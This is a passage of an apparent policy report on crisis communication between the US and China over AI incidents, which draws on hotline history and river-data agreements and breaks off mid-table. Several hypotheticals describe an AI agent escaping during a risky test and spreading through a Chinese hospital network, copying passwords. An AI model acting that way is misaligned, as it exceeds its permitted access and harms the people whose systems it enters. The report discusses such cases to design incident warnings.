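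Research by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson suggests that states are more willing to share secrets when those secrets will be well protected. They study governments that hesitate to reveal evidence of another state's violations because doing so may expose how they obtained it. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), they found that governments gave the International Atomic Energy Agency more intelligence after it began protecting such material better. Their evidence concerns intelligence about other countries, though, and a government may be more reluctant to hand over its own secrets.

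An AI agency of this kind would hold both countries' most sensitive figures in one place, so every major intelligence service would try to break into it. Sending reports through the agency would also delay them. That delay is tolerable for an annual list of training runs but dangerous for an urgent incident notice, which should go directly from one government to the other.

### Fixing a statement without revealing it

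A cryptographic commitment lets a government fix a statement now and reveal it later. It resembles handing over a locked box and keeping the key. A small calculation shows how it works:

1. The sender wants to commit to a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which it writes as 12.
2. It picks a secret random number, say 57, and joins the two to make 1257.
3. It squares 1257, divides the result by 997 and keeps the remainder, 801. On 1 March it sends the receiver only this number, the "fingerprint".
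4. On 1 September it reveals 12 and 57.
5. The receiver repeats the calculation, gets 801 and knows that the figure matches the fingerprint from March.

If the sender instead claimed in September that the figure had been 30, the same random number would give 368, which does not match.

This toy version is easy to cheat. It has fewer than a thousand possible fingerprints, so the sender could search for another random number that gives a false figure the same fingerprint, 801. Real systems use a public function such as SHA-256, which accepts a text of almost any length and has 2²⁵⁶ possible fingerprints, about 10⁷⁷. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. Both governments should use a well-tested public function, because Bucknall and colleagues warn that a rival could hide a back door in verification tools that the two sides develop together.

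Without the random number, the receiver could uncover the secret by calculating the fingerprint of every plausible statement and looking for a match. Ninety possible sizes, 100 sites and 365 start dates give only 3,285,000 combinations, which an ordinary computer can test in seconds. Adding a random number with 256 binary digits makes that search infeasible.

Until the sender reveals the statement, the receiver knows only that one exists and when the commitment arrived. A commitment therefore gives no early warning and cannot replace an incident notice. It also proves only that the statement has not changed, so the statement may still be false. A government that commits to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the real figure is twice as high can reveal its false statement in September, and the fingerprint will still match.

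A commitment is useful when the sender might otherwise change its story to fit what the receiver has discovered. Suppose a government sends its rival a fingerprint of the entry for each of its large data centres in January. In June the rival spots an unfamiliar site on satellite images and asks about it. The government can reveal the entry for that site and keep the others secret. If it left the site out in January, it cannot add an entry later without the rival noticing.

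Commitments could also support a claim that an incident was an accident. A company could commit to its plan for a risky test before starting the test, then reveal the plan through its government if an agent escaped. This would show that the company had not invented the test after being accused, although a government planning an attack could prepare the same cover story.

The sender could still cheat by committing to two contradictory statements and later revealing only the convenient one. To prevent this, the governments should number the fingerprints, allow only one per run or site, and set a date by which the sender must reveal the statement behind each. A government that refused to reveal a statement would keep its secret, but the other side would know which statement was missing.

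## Who sends the message and who answers

An accurate incident notice is useless if nobody in the other government receives it. The United States and China have had a hotline between their presidents since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008, but in several crises Chinese officials did not take American calls.

### One message, step by step

Suppose an American developer finds that one of its agents is inside the network of a Chinese hospital group. The developer tells the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main office for testing advanced models, at 5 pm on a Friday in January, when it is 6 am on Saturday in Beijing. Beijing is 13 hours ahead of Washington in winter and 12 in summer, so ordinary office hours in the two capitals never overlap.

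CAISI's engineers draft the notice, which is quick if they have an agreed form to fill in. Other officials then have to clear it, checking that it reveals no secrets. If the State Department, the National Security Agency and the White House all want to approve the draft, CAISI can't send it until the slowest of them has done so. The agencies could avoid this delay by agreeing in advance that a duty officer may release a standard form without further approval.

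Translation can introduce errors as well as delay. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a hurried translator could make a safety failure sound like a hostile breach. With fixed entries in both languages, only the free text would need translating.

The Chinese office then has to authenticate the message, because a hacker could forge one to provoke a crisis. With a digital signature, the sender's computer combines the message with a secret key to produce a code. The receiver checks the code with a matching public key, which the two offices have exchanged in person. The signature shows who sent the message and that nobody altered it.

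After a duty officer confirms receipt, a specialist works out which systems to examine and what to block. Someone with more authority decides how the government will respond and approves a reply. The times in the table are invented, but they show where preparation would help most.

| Stage | Prepared offices | Unprepared offices |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 20 minutes | 3 hours |
| Clearance | 30 minutes | 24 hours |
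| Translation | 10 minutes | 2 hours |
| Authentication and receipt | 5 minutes | 12 hours |
| Technical reading | 30 minutes | 6 hours |
| Decision and reply | 25 minutes | 72 hours |
| Total | 2 hours | 119 hours, or almost 5 days |

In the unprepared case, clearance and the final decision take 96 of the 119 hours, so faster equipment would save little time. The hospitals also shouldn't have to wait for the diplomatic reply. If the specialist is allowed to warn them directly, they can start blocking the agent after 95 minutes in the prepared case and 47 hours in the unprepared one.

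### Belgrade and Hainan

The American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999 is the case most like an AI incident notice, because the United States wanted to explain that it had made a mistake. President Bill Clinton tried to reach President Jiang Zemin that weekend but could not get through, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hotline Between China, U.S. Runs Cold in Crisis* (1999). *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference* (2000), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records that they did not speak until the night of 14 May. By then the ministry had announced that China was suspending high-level military exchanges and postponing arms control talks.

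On 1 April 2001, a US Navy reconnaissance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. China detained the 24 crew members for 11 days, and the two governments disagreed over whether Washington would "apologize", according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001*. The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, recalled in The Wire China that the foreign ministry was not taking the embassy's calls that morning. By noon in Beijing, the collision was CNN's lead story, according to a US diplomat's account published by ADST (2016), an American oral history association.

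Sources disagree on how long the silence lasted. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) puts it at 12 hours, while Pacific Forum (2022), a research institute in Hawaii, says China answered no calls for 24 hours. They also disagree on which line was involved. Elmgren and Koh write that calls on the presidential hotline went unanswered, but Pacific Forum says nobody used that hotline. Prueher's first-hand account supports Pacific Forum, since he describes calls from the embassy to the foreign ministry.

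### The Defense Telephone Link

The Defense Telephone Link, the line between the defence ministries, normally requires 48 hours' notice before a call, a requirement Elmgren and Koh criticise. Under the Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015), however, either side may request a call without notice during a crisis. If the requested official is unavailable, someone else can take the call.

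The rules are still slow for a fast-moving AI incident. A side that wants to talk proposes a call in writing and names the caller, the person it wants to reach and the reason. The other side should accept or refuse in writing within 24 hours, and the call should preferably take place within 48 hours of the proposal. A government could therefore follow the procedure and still not speak to the other side for two days. The mechanism is also voluntary, and the rules explicitly allow a side to refuse a call.

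The link has had one well-known success. In autumn 2020, US officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack before the American election. General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, called his Chinese counterpart to reassure him. Freeman and McFarland partly credit unofficial meetings between experts, through which the Pentagon had learned of China's fears.

Other attempts failed. Milley and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin could not reach their Chinese counterparts during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022. According to Elmgren and Koh, China did not formally suspend the link then, but made it effectively unusable by cancelling related military dialogues. In February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Austin requested a call within hours, but China's defence minister declined. His ministry said the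 United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" (Fortune, 2023).

### Why Beijing does not answer

Chinese leaders suspect that hotlines make American risk-taking safer. Freeman and McFarland, both former China specialists at the US Institute of Peace, write that on this view a hotline is like a seatbelt for a speeding driver. According to The Independent, Chinese leaders see a hotline as a way for Washington to talk its way out of the consequences of a provocation. They could be just as suspicious of an American notice saying that an AI agent had escaped by accident.

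Freeman and McFarland also describe an organisational obstacle. Chinese officials below the top leadership have little authority to respond, and those who deal directly with a foreign government risk being accused of acting under foreign influence. They therefore wait for the leaders to consult and choose a position, which can take days. This would explain silence even when nobody in Beijing wants the crisis to grow.

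The 2020 call suggests that China answers when it fears an imminent attack and wants to know American intentions. An AI agent spreading through Chinese hospitals might create a similar need. But one successful call is weak evidence, and the public record is incomplete. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, notes that most crisis communications are classified and that nobody can know how a crisis would have gone without the hotline. The press may also report refused calls more often than successful ones.

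### The maritime agreement

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement has outlasted many crises, although its talks were suspended after Pelosi's visit. It provides only for meetings, so neither side has to keep someone on call to answer at night. After the talks resumed, officials met in Shanghai in April 2025 to discuss unsafe conduct by Chinese ships and aircraft. The Watch, a defence journal, judged that these and other recent military talks had not produced a reliable crisis link.

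The AI dialogue that Godek and Elmgren modelled on the agreement would have a coordinating group and subgroups that include technical officials, industry and both civilian and military cybersecurity staff. The record suggests that such a body could do its routine work, but gives little reason to expect a quick reply in a crisis. Freeman and McFarland find that China often suspends contacts during a crisis and negotiates new ones afterwards, so even a forum that has lasted for decades can be closed when it is most needed.

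### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

Under a 1987 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union each opened a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, and Russia later took over the Soviet one. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the defence ministry. Their staff work around the clock and exchange written messages over a dedicated link. Most of the messages are routine, such as advance notices of missile launches, and follow fixed formats.

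In 2013, the two governments agreed to use the same link for questions about cyber incidents that appeared to come from the other's territory. An AI channel would need to handle the same kind of question.

Receiving a message at one of these centres is an ordinary task for the person on duty. On the Defense Telephone Link, a named official has to agree to talk, and when tensions are high that agreement is a political signal. A written channel lets a government confirm that it has received a message without replying to it. Freeman and McFarland describe Ruhl's proposal for a text-based US-China hotline on which a junior official could acknowledge a message without formally answering it. The official could then let the sender know that the message had arrived without committing the government to anything.

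Text also suits the content of AI notices, because a specialist can copy an exact network address from a written message. It gives both sides time to read before they respond, which was one reason the first Washington-Moscow hotline used telegraph equipment. The two governments set up that hotline because their communication had been too slow. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, American leaders had to wait while staff decoded and translated Soviet messages. The Soviet embassy in Washington sent its telegrams through a commercial office, and the ambassador could only hope that the messenger carrying them would not stop to chat on the way.

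### Does routine use help?

The practical case for the regular non-emergency messages that Elmgren and Koh want is easy to calculate. Suppose a fault, such as an empty night shift, stops messages from getting through one time in ten. Twelve monthly messages would all get through with probability

0.9¹² ≈ 28%,

so the offices would have more than a one-in-four chance of not discovering the fault in a year. With a message every week, that chance falls to about 0.4%. Messages sent only during office hours would never reveal an empty night shift, so the times should vary.

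The evidence is much weaker that using a line routinely makes a government answer it in a crisis. Pacific Forum reports that the American and Chinese militaries used the Defense Telephone Link regularly for routine business, but apparently not when a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone in 2016. Washington and Moscow used their presidential hotline dozens of times during the Cold War, according to Freeman and McFarland, but they also shared a strong fear of nuclear war, so it is hard to tell how much practice mattered.

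Routine calls on the Defense Telephone Link were arranged between senior people, who could decline the next one. A weekly exchange between duty officers would let them practise what they have to do in an emergency. It would also give early warning if a government closed the channel for political reasons. If the messages stopped during a trade dispute, the other side would know that week and could arrange another route before an incident occurred.

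### Civilian or military hosts

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department lead for the United States, with support from CAISI. State has diplomats and experience running a nuclear risk reduction centre. CAISI has agreements with leading developers to test their models before release, so its staff know whom to call. The nuclear centre has a director from State and a deputy from the armed forces. An AI centre could take its deputy from CAISI instead.

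Elmgren and Koh would pair China's foreign ministry with the Cyberspace Administration of China, its main AI regulator. The ministry is the natural counterpart of the US State Department, and the regulator has the technical knowledge. They also consider letting the regulator lead, so that notices would reach specialists immediately.

They prefer civilian agencies because military contacts are especially exposed to political shocks. The record only partly supports this. After Pelosi's visit, China also suspended talks on law enforcement and climate change, according to ChinaTalk, and in 2001 the civilian foreign ministry did not take the embassy's calls. A better argument is that most advanced AI developers are private companies, which civilian offices already deal with. A message from an AI regulator about a company's failed test also looks less like a military signal than the same message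 from a general.

Military offices would still have to handle some incidents. If an experimental naval drone stopped obeying commands near a Chinese ship, officers at sea would need the warning. Godek and Elmgren propose adapting existing defence channels to handle military AI incidents in the physical world. A civilian desk would need a rule for passing messages to the military within minutes, since it might be the first to learn that a commercial model was running on the drone.

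### Divided authority

Neither civilian pairing puts knowledge and power in the same office, which Asia Society calls the "expertise-authority gap". CAISI knows most about testing models, but its arrangements with developers are voluntary and it cannot block a release. If Beijing asked whether an agent had been stopped, CAISI would have to rely on the developer's answer.

CAISI's political position is also weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the centre's new director four days after he started, because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its model evaluations. The State Department also has a continuity problem, because the next administration did not keep the post of the envoy who helped lead the 2024 Geneva talks.

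China's foreign ministry can receive a notice but lacks the rank to direct the regulator, the police or the armed forces. The Cyberspace Administration has better access to China's leaders. Cai Qi, in effect Xi's chief of staff, sits on the Communist Party commission that oversees it, and Asia Society expects the agency's warnings about AI to reach the leadership quickly. But the agency also controls online content, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has no exact counterpart in China. The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of institutes and does not test models itself.

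Bessent, who leads the talks for Washington, has the president's confidence, but the Treasury has little experience with AI and his staff is small. MacCarthy and Schonander want delegations to pair senior officials with technical experts, and they link the stalled Geneva talks to the lack of such pairing.

The same pairing could work for the channel if the senior officials decide before an incident what staff may do. Bessent and He could sign a standing instruction that lets duty staff at the technical agencies acknowledge messages, ask factual questions and warn victims without further approval. This would also protect a Chinese duty officer, who could point to written permission to talk to foreigners. The diplomats would receive every message at the same time as the duty staff and handle apologies, blame and anything else that commits a government. Leaders could still withdraw the instruction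 in a dispute, but they would have to choose to stop replying, rather than staff staying silent by default.

### What a drill would test

The governments could test these arrangements with a drill before they depend on them. One government would send a practice notice, marked as an exercise in both languages, at an unannounced hour within an agreed month. Each office would record when it finished its stage. If the process took nine hours and clearance accounted for seven of them, the governments would know to change the clearance rule.

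The drill should also test whether the receiver understands the message. Suppose the practice notice describes an agent that has copied passwords but changed no files. The receiving specialist writes down what happened, which systems are at risk and what to do first, and the sender compares the answers with what it meant. If the specialist recommends restoring files from backup instead of changing the passwords, the form or its translation needs to be revised.

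Some drills should include complications:

- a message with an invalid signature, which the receiver should reject and query over a second line;
- a senior official who cannot be reached, so that a deputy has to decide;
- a correction that arrives an hour after the first notice and contradicts part of it;
- a civilian incident that turns out to involve a military system.

The Defense Telephone Link already has a procedure for learning from such results. Its 2015 rules call for officials to meet every year and discuss the circumstances of all proposed calls, which would include refused ones. The two governments could review drills and real notices on an AI channel in the same way, but they should meet within weeks of every real incident.

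Staff in a drill have no political reason to stay silent, so good results would not show that Beijing or Washington would answer after another collision or embassy bombing. A drill already scheduled when a dispute began would test this better. If one side cancelled it, the other would learn how much the channel depended on good relations, at a time when no hospital needed a warning.

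## The record of river-data agreements

River-data agreements provide much more evidence about routine exchange between rivals than crisis hotlines do, because governments seldom use the hotlines. States that share rivers have sent each other measurements for decades, often while quarrelling over territory, dams or the water itself.

### What upstream states send

A river gauge records the height of the water, which engineers convert into flow (in cubic metres per second) using earlier measurements from the same spot. Upstream states may also send data on rainfall, reservoir levels, water quality and withdrawals by farms and cities, as well as plans for new dams.

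A downstream state most urgently needs data on river height, flow and rainfall, because they give warning of floods. PreventionWeb's *Shared waters and data exchange* reports that data from Zimbabwe have improved flood forecasts for the Pungwe river, which flows into Mozambique. The length of the warning depends on how often the data arrive. A flood travelling at 3 metres per second would take about 28 hours to reach a border town 300 km downstream of a gauge. If the flood passed the gauge just after a reading, the town would have to wait for the next reading to be warned.

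| Readings sent | Shortest warning for the town |
|---|---|
| Once a month | None |
| Once a day | 4 hours |
| Four times a day | 22 hours |
| Eight times a day | 25 hours |
| Every hour | 27 hours |

Sharing out water in the dry season needs a complete record, but the record can arrive days later.

China and Vietnam, which have a long-running dispute in the South China Sea, publish an unusual amount of detail about their river-data exchange. They send each other readings four times a day from 15 May to 31 October, and eight times a day in severe floods, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam, China step up hydrological information sharing, early disaster warnings*. Their staff also check odd figures with each other immediately through messaging apps. When a typhoon caused floods in August 2026, Vietnam doubled its reports at China's request.

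On 16 November the two countries agreed on when to switch to hourly reports. The trigger is a flow of 4,000 cubic metres per second at Lao Cai in Vietnam, where the Red River enters from China, or 2,500 at Ping'er in China, on a river that flows in from Vietnam. Both gauges are in the downstream country, so the receiver can see for itself when hourly data are due.

### Treaty clauses and actual exchange

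International law requires countries to share river data only in general terms. The 1997 United Nations convention on shared watercourses obliges its members to exchange "readily available" data regularly, but doesn't say how often. Members must also give notice of projects that may significantly affect a neighbour. *When the law is unclear*, by Hasan, Salar and colleagues, reports that China and Turkey, both upstream powers, cast two of the three votes against the convention, and that India and Pakistan abstained.

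Andrea Gerlak, Jonathan Lautze and Mark Giordano searched 287 agreements on shared waters, signed between 1900 and 2007, for clauses on exchanging data. A summary by IISD (2013), a policy institute, reports that 37% contained a direct mechanism for exchange, while others relied on indirect means such as advance notice of projects. The share with a direct mechanism grew from less than 20% before the Second World War to more than 50% after the Cold War.

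Only 29% of the agreements that provided for data exchange called for it at regular intervals. If that percentage refers to the agreements with a direct mechanism, the number with a regular exchange is

287 × 0.37 × 0.29 ≈ 31,

or about one agreement in nine. The three researchers suggest that states prefer to send data on request or after particular events, and that some keep the timing vague on purpose.

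*The Devil's in the Details* (Mukuyu, Lautze and colleagues, 2020), a study for the International Water Management Institute (IWMI), a research organisation, examines whether any data arrived, which a count of clauses cannot show. The researchers started with the world's 286 shared river basins and selected those with both a data clause and a joint organisation whose permanent staff could speak for the whole basin. In 2019 they sent a questionnaire to 32 of these organisations, and 25 gave usable answers.

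| Type of data | Basins that exchange it |
|---|---|
| River flow | 76% |
| Acidity and conductivity of the water | 44% |
| Reservoir storage | 36% |
| Groundwater levels | 32% |
| Withdrawals from rivers | 28% |

Only 40% of the 25 basins surveyed exchanged flow data daily or more often. In six, the organisation reported no exchange of flow data, although every basin had a treaty clause that mentioned data. Practice elsewhere is probably worse, because the survey covered basins with unusually well-developed cooperation. The answers also came from the organisations themselves, which have an interest in appearing useful.

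Flow data show a neighbour how much water is coming, while data on storage and withdrawals show what the upstream state has done with it. States exchange storage and withdrawal data less, perhaps partly out of secrecy, but also because some governments do not collect the figures.

Data protocols, which detail what countries should send and how, helped less than Mukuyu and colleagues had expected. Of the ten basins that exchanged flow data at least daily, eight had no protocol. Protocols were more common among the thirteen basins that exchanged water-quality data, eight of which had one.

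One possible explanation is that countries write protocols where exchange is already going badly. Some protocols also require little. The Nile's interim procedures require data only when a project needs them, and the Mekong's call for "timely" exchange but leave the details to national committees. *Data exchange protocols in shared waters* reports that mistrust and mismatched policies weakened the Mekong procedures, and that scarce resources and the protection of national interests limited a protocol on the Okavango in southern Africa.

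How often basins exchanged data was more clearly linked to how they sent it. Two of the nine basins that relied on email alone exchanged flow data daily, compared with eight of the ten that used the telephone, an online platform or several channels. But countries that need daily forecasts are more likely to install a fast system, so frequent exchange may have led to the technology rather than the other way round.

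### China and India on the Brahmaputra

The Brahmaputra rises in Tibet, where it is called the Yarlung Tsangpo, and flows through north-eastern India into Bangladesh. China and India have no water treaty. Under memorandums signed in 2002 and 2005, China sent India flood-season readings for the Brahmaputra and another river, the Sutlej. India paid about 10 million rupees a year for them, a little over $100,000, according to *Two countries and a shared river*, an opinion column in The Indian Express. A joint expert group, created in 2006, discusses the data and how India has used them.

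China was due to send India Brahmaputra readings from 15 May to 15 October each year, but India received none in 2017. Floods that season killed more than 150 people in Assam and Uttar Pradesh, though nobody has shown how many better data would have saved. From mid-June, Indian and Chinese troops confronted each other for 73 days at Doklam, a disputed plateau where China was building a road.

China's explanation was technical. It said that it was upgrading its stations in Tibet and could not supply the data. Many in India believed that Beijing was punishing them for Doklam. Several facts support the Indian account:

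- Bangladeshi officials said in 2017 that they were still receiving readings from three Chinese stations in Tibet.
- The Chinese newspaper Global Times publicised an expert's view that India had to withdraw from Doklam before the data could resume, as Geopolitical Monitor reported.
- When China announced in March 2018 that it would resume, its foreign ministry cited a "humanitarian spirit" and a shared wish to improve relations, according to Firstpost. It could simply have said that the work on the stations was complete.

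The dates fit the Indian account less well. Geopolitical Monitor pointed out that the data stopped before the standoff began. The first readings were due on 15 May, about a month before troops met at Doklam, so the standoff cannot explain why they failed to arrive. An earlier dispute might explain it, since India had angered China in April by allowing the Dalai Lama to visit a region that China claims. The return of the data fits either account. Dialogue Earth's *China resumes sharing Brahmaputra water flow data with India* reports that China resumed on 15 May 2018, the first day of the next season and some months after relations had begun to improve.

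Politics probably prolonged the interruption, even if building work contributed to it. India could not confirm the cause because it could not visit the stations, and it could not tell from downstream whether a gauge was broken or a reading had been withheld.

The data stopped coming again after Indian and Chinese soldiers fought at Galwan, on another part of the border, in 2020. The Brahmaputra memorandum had lapsed by mid-2025. In July 2025, China began building the world's largest hydropower project on the river, just upstream of the Indian border. The five planned power stations would together generate nearly three times as much electricity as the Three Gorges Dam, according to ETV Bharat's *Brahmaputra Concerns Put India-China River Mechanism Back In Focus* (2026).

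The Tibet dam has made an agreement harder to reach because India now wants more than flood readings. Deccan Chronicle's *India Seeks China River Data as Tibet Mega Dam Sparks Concerns* (2026) reported that in August 2026 India pressed China to resume sending flow data and asked for details of upstream projects. The Week's *Amid warming ties, India pushes China for transborder rivers, hydro projects meet* (2026) reported that India made the request during severe floods in Assam.

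Later that month the two governments agreed to hold the expert group's meeting in September and to stay in contact about data, according to Business Standard's *India, China to hold trans-border rivers mechanism meeting in September* (2026). They did not announce that the readings would resume. At the same talks they agreed to add two military hotlines on the border, according to Xinhua's *China-India boundary meeting reaches 8-point consensus* (2026), so better relations do not automatically bring the river data back.

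China was more forthcoming with Nepal after a disaster that struck both countries. On 26 August 2026, a glacier collapse in Nepal sent a mudslide into a Chinese border port and destroyed gauges there. A week later, China was sending Nepal daily updates on dangerous lakes and on its emergency measurements, although the two countries had yet to sign an agreement on sharing river data, according to Xinhua's *China to continue hydrological information sharing with Nepal to support disaster response* (2026). The case shows that stations in the region do fail, and that an upstream state can still send useful information when they do.

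### India and Pakistan on the Indus

The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 has much stronger terms. It gives India the use of three eastern rivers and Pakistan the use of three western ones, most of which reach Pakistan through India. According to Hasan and colleagues, each country must send the other, once a month, its daily records of river flow at every observation site and of withdrawals into canals. Each country also appoints a commissioner to the Permanent Indus Commission, which oversees the exchange.

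Monthly data let each side check how much water the other has taken, but they come too late to warn of a flood that arrives within days. India and Pakistan therefore made separate arrangements for flood warnings. The Indus Waters Treaty stayed in force through wars in 1965 and 1971 and the fighting at Kargil in 1999.

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of supporting cross-border terrorism and announced the next day that it was putting the treaty "in abeyance". Pakistan denied involvement and argued that the treaty does not allow one side to suspend it. India openly gave a political reason for stopping the exchange, so the dispute, unlike the one in the Brahmaputra case, is about whether India had the right to act on that reason rather than about why the exchange stopped.

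India continued to send Pakistan some flood warnings. During the monsoon of August 2025, it sent warnings of high water through its High Commission in Islamabad and described them as humanitarian. Pakistani officials used the warnings but objected that India had bypassed the Permanent Indus Commission. Alerts take longer to pass through diplomats than directly between engineers, and a general warning of high water is less useful than a series of readings from which forecasters can calculate the peak.

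In 2026, the Indian Express column still listed the suspension as a current Indian policy, and likened India's treatment of Pakistan on the Indus to China's treatment of India on the Brahmaputra. Pakistan's present arrangement is closer to the Chinese one than to the treaty, since India chooses when to send warnings.

### China and the lower Mekong states

The Mekong flows from China through or along Myanmar, Laos, Thailand, Cambodia and Vietnam. The last four belong to the Mekong River Commission, which runs a shared monitoring and forecasting system. China has declined to join and operates a chain of large dams upstream. Since 2002 it has sent the commission flood-season readings from two stations, and in October 2020 it agreed to send them all year.

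The extension followed an argument about the 2019 drought. In April 2020 the American research company Eyes on Earth, with US government funding, used satellite data to argue that China's dams had held back water while the upper basin was wetter than usual. Chinese officials replied that the upper basin was also in drought and that the dams had helped by releasing water. Six months later China promised the year-round data. The timing suggests that outside pressure contributed, though China had already been discussing closer cooperation with its neighbours.

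The additional data did not guarantee timely notice of changes in dam releases. On 5 January 2021, China told its neighbours that it had cut the flow from its Jinghong dam by almost half for work on power lines. Gauges in Thailand had already been recording a fall for several days. River levels from two stations can confirm such a cut, but fishermen and farmers need to know about it beforehand.

The exchange has lasted, and diplomacy on the river continues. According to VietnamPlus' *Le Vietnam et la Chine renforcent leur coopération dans l’alerte précoce*, ministers from China and the lower Mekong countries were due to hold their second water conference in Hanoi in November 2026, and China and Vietnam also agreed on the hourly reports for their other rivers. Vietnam was still completing its internal procedures for those reports, so the new thresholds have no track record yet.

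### India and Bangladesh

India, the upstream state on the Ganges, shares the river's dry-season flow with Bangladesh under a 1996 treaty. The split is based on measurements at Farakka, a barrage close to the border. The two countries take many of these measurements together, so neither has to rely on the other's word.

On 1 January 2026, two Indian engineers started work at the Hardinge Bridge in Bangladesh and a Bangladeshi team of four started at Farakka. Both teams were to record water levels every ten days until the end of May, according to ETV Bharat's *India, Bangladesh Begin Joint Water Measurements As Ganges Treaty Enters Final Year* (2026). Relations had been poor since August 2024, when Bangladesh's prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, lost power and fled to India. Bangladesh gave the Indian team extra security, and the work went ahead. By comparison, a joint working group on trade did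 not meet for about three years.

Flood data have been less dependable. In August 2024, Bangladeshi officials accused India of releasing water from the Dumbur dam, on a smaller shared river, without warning. India replied that the dam had released the water automatically. It said it had sent readings until the flood caused a power cut, which interrupted communications. If that account is right, the link failed when Bangladesh most needed it. A second route for the same readings would have protected Bangladesh whichever account was true.

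The Ganges treaty, the only water-sharing treaty for any of the 54 rivers that India and Bangladesh share, is due to expire on 12 December 2026. Bangladesh wants a new or amended text that guarantees it a minimum amount of water, as a 1977 agreement did. India has answered that this should be discussed in the Joint Rivers Commission, according to Indian Defense News' *India, Bangladesh Maintain Formal Mechanism For Ganga Treaty Talks* (2026). The joint measurements have continued through bad relations, but they depend on the treaty and could end when it expires.

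### Satellites and Ethiopia's Nile dam

A downstream state no longer depends entirely on its neighbour's gauges. Satellite images with a resolution of 10 metres or coarser are mostly free, and they show how far a reservoir has spread. Combined with a map of the valley from before the flooding, they reveal roughly how much water the reservoir holds. The flow out of the dam is then approximately

outflow = inflow − increase in storage.

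If a reservoir covering 1,000 square kilometres rises by 86 centimetres in ten days, its storage grows by 860 million cubic metres, or about 1,000 cubic metres per second. If the inflow estimated from rainfall data is 3,000 cubic metres per second, about 2,000 must be flowing out. But if that estimate could be wrong by 20%, the outflow could be anywhere between 1,400 and 2,600. Evaporation and seepage add further errors.

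Ethiopia began filling the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam on the Blue Nile in 2020. The dam is close to the border with Sudan, whose own Roseires dam is not far downstream. *Embedding data-driven tools in transboundary water governance* (2025), a brief from the International Water Resources Association (IWRA), reports that the two governments exchanged too little information for Sudanese engineers to plan, so researchers developed a forecast based on satellite data. The brief warns that the forecast could not replace ground measurements and open exchange, which Sudan needed to judge the risks and run its dams accordingly.

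Satellites also cannot reveal a decision that operators have not yet carried out. If Ethiopia planned to close a gate on Monday, Sudan could see the effect only later in the week. Gaps in ground measurements can prolong a dispute for years. When the level of Lake Victoria fell between 2000 and 2006, important data on its water balance were missing, and those involved used the uncertainty to promote rival explanations and avoid blame.

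Because of this partial view, an upstream state can no longer hide a filling reservoir, and a false storage figure is likely to be found out. It can still withhold precise readings and advance notice of releases, which are the most useful data for a neighbour facing a flood. Outside observers of AI are in a comparable position when they can see a data centre but not its workload.

### What went with steady exchange

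The table compares the cases by who depends on whom and what happened when relations or conditions became difficult.

| Exchange | Dependence | Basis | Under strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| China and Vietnam, border rivers | Each is downstream on one river | Memorandum and fixed schedule | More reports during floods |
| India and Bangladesh, Ganges | Bangladesh on India | Treaty and joint measurement | Measurements continued in 2026 |
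| China and the lower Mekong | Downstream states on China | Readings from two stations | Readings continued, but notice of a cut in flow came late |
| India and Pakistan, Indus | Pakistan on India | Treaty, commission and monthly data | India suspended the treaty in 2025 but sent some flood warnings |
| China and India, Brahmaputra | India on China | Paid memorandum, now lapsed | Data stopped in 2017 and again after 2020 |

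A narrow scope seems to help. The steadier exchanges cover water levels and flows at a few named places, and flow is the most widely shared item in the IWMI survey. The institute's brief *Data sharing in transboundary waters* advises countries to start with a short list of the data they need most. But the Brahmaputra exchange was equally narrow, and that did not protect it from political disputes.

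The evidence that clear need matters is somewhat better. The brief compares how fully countries in different African basins receive the data they want. They came closest where they shared dams or faced a pressing danger, such as floods on the Pungwe or low water in Lake Chad, and fell furthest short in the Limpopo, Ruvuma, Okavango and Volta basins. A disaster can also create the need. After floods from Bhutan devastated northern Bengal in October 2025, Bhutan agreed to supply real-time rainfall and river data and to install more gauges, according to Millennium Post's *Bhutan agrees to share river discharge data with Bengal*.

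India needs China's readings on the Brahmaputra, but need on one side is not enough to make an exchange reliable. China loses little if it withholds the readings. If it withheld readings from Vietnam, Vietnam might do the same, and China would lose warning of floods arriving from upstream on the rivers they share. That difference may explain much of the contrast between China's two exchanges, although China's border dispute with India is also more violent.

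Joint bodies have a mixed record. Indian and Bangladeshi engineers kept measuring the Ganges together, but the Indus commission could not prevent a suspension ordered by India's leaders. Turkey, Iraq and Syria had a technical committee for the Tigris and Euphrates that exchanged a good deal of data over 16 meetings. According to Hasan and colleagues, it collapsed in 1993 because its members disagreed about sovereignty over the rivers and about whether they formed one basin. Later memorandums have produced very little data. Unlike the Ganges teams, the committee had to resolve the main political dispute as well as exchange measurements.

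Fixed schedules make interruptions easy to notice. India knew on 15 May 2017 that readings were late, whereas a country that receives data only "when necessary" might not notice for weeks. But schedules do not compel a government to send anything, and that includes the Indus treaty's, which was the most binding.

None of this proves that the features caused the exchange. States that get on well may both sign agreements and share data, which can make the evidence misleading. In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs of countries, half are friendly and half are hostile. Friendly pairs sign an agreement 80% of the time and share data 90% of the time. Hostile pairs sign 20% of the time and share 30% of the time. Within each group, pairs that sign are no more likely to share data than pairs that don't.

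| | Pairs | Pairs that share data |
|---|---|---|
| With an agreement | 40 friendly, 10 hostile | 36 + 3 = 39 |
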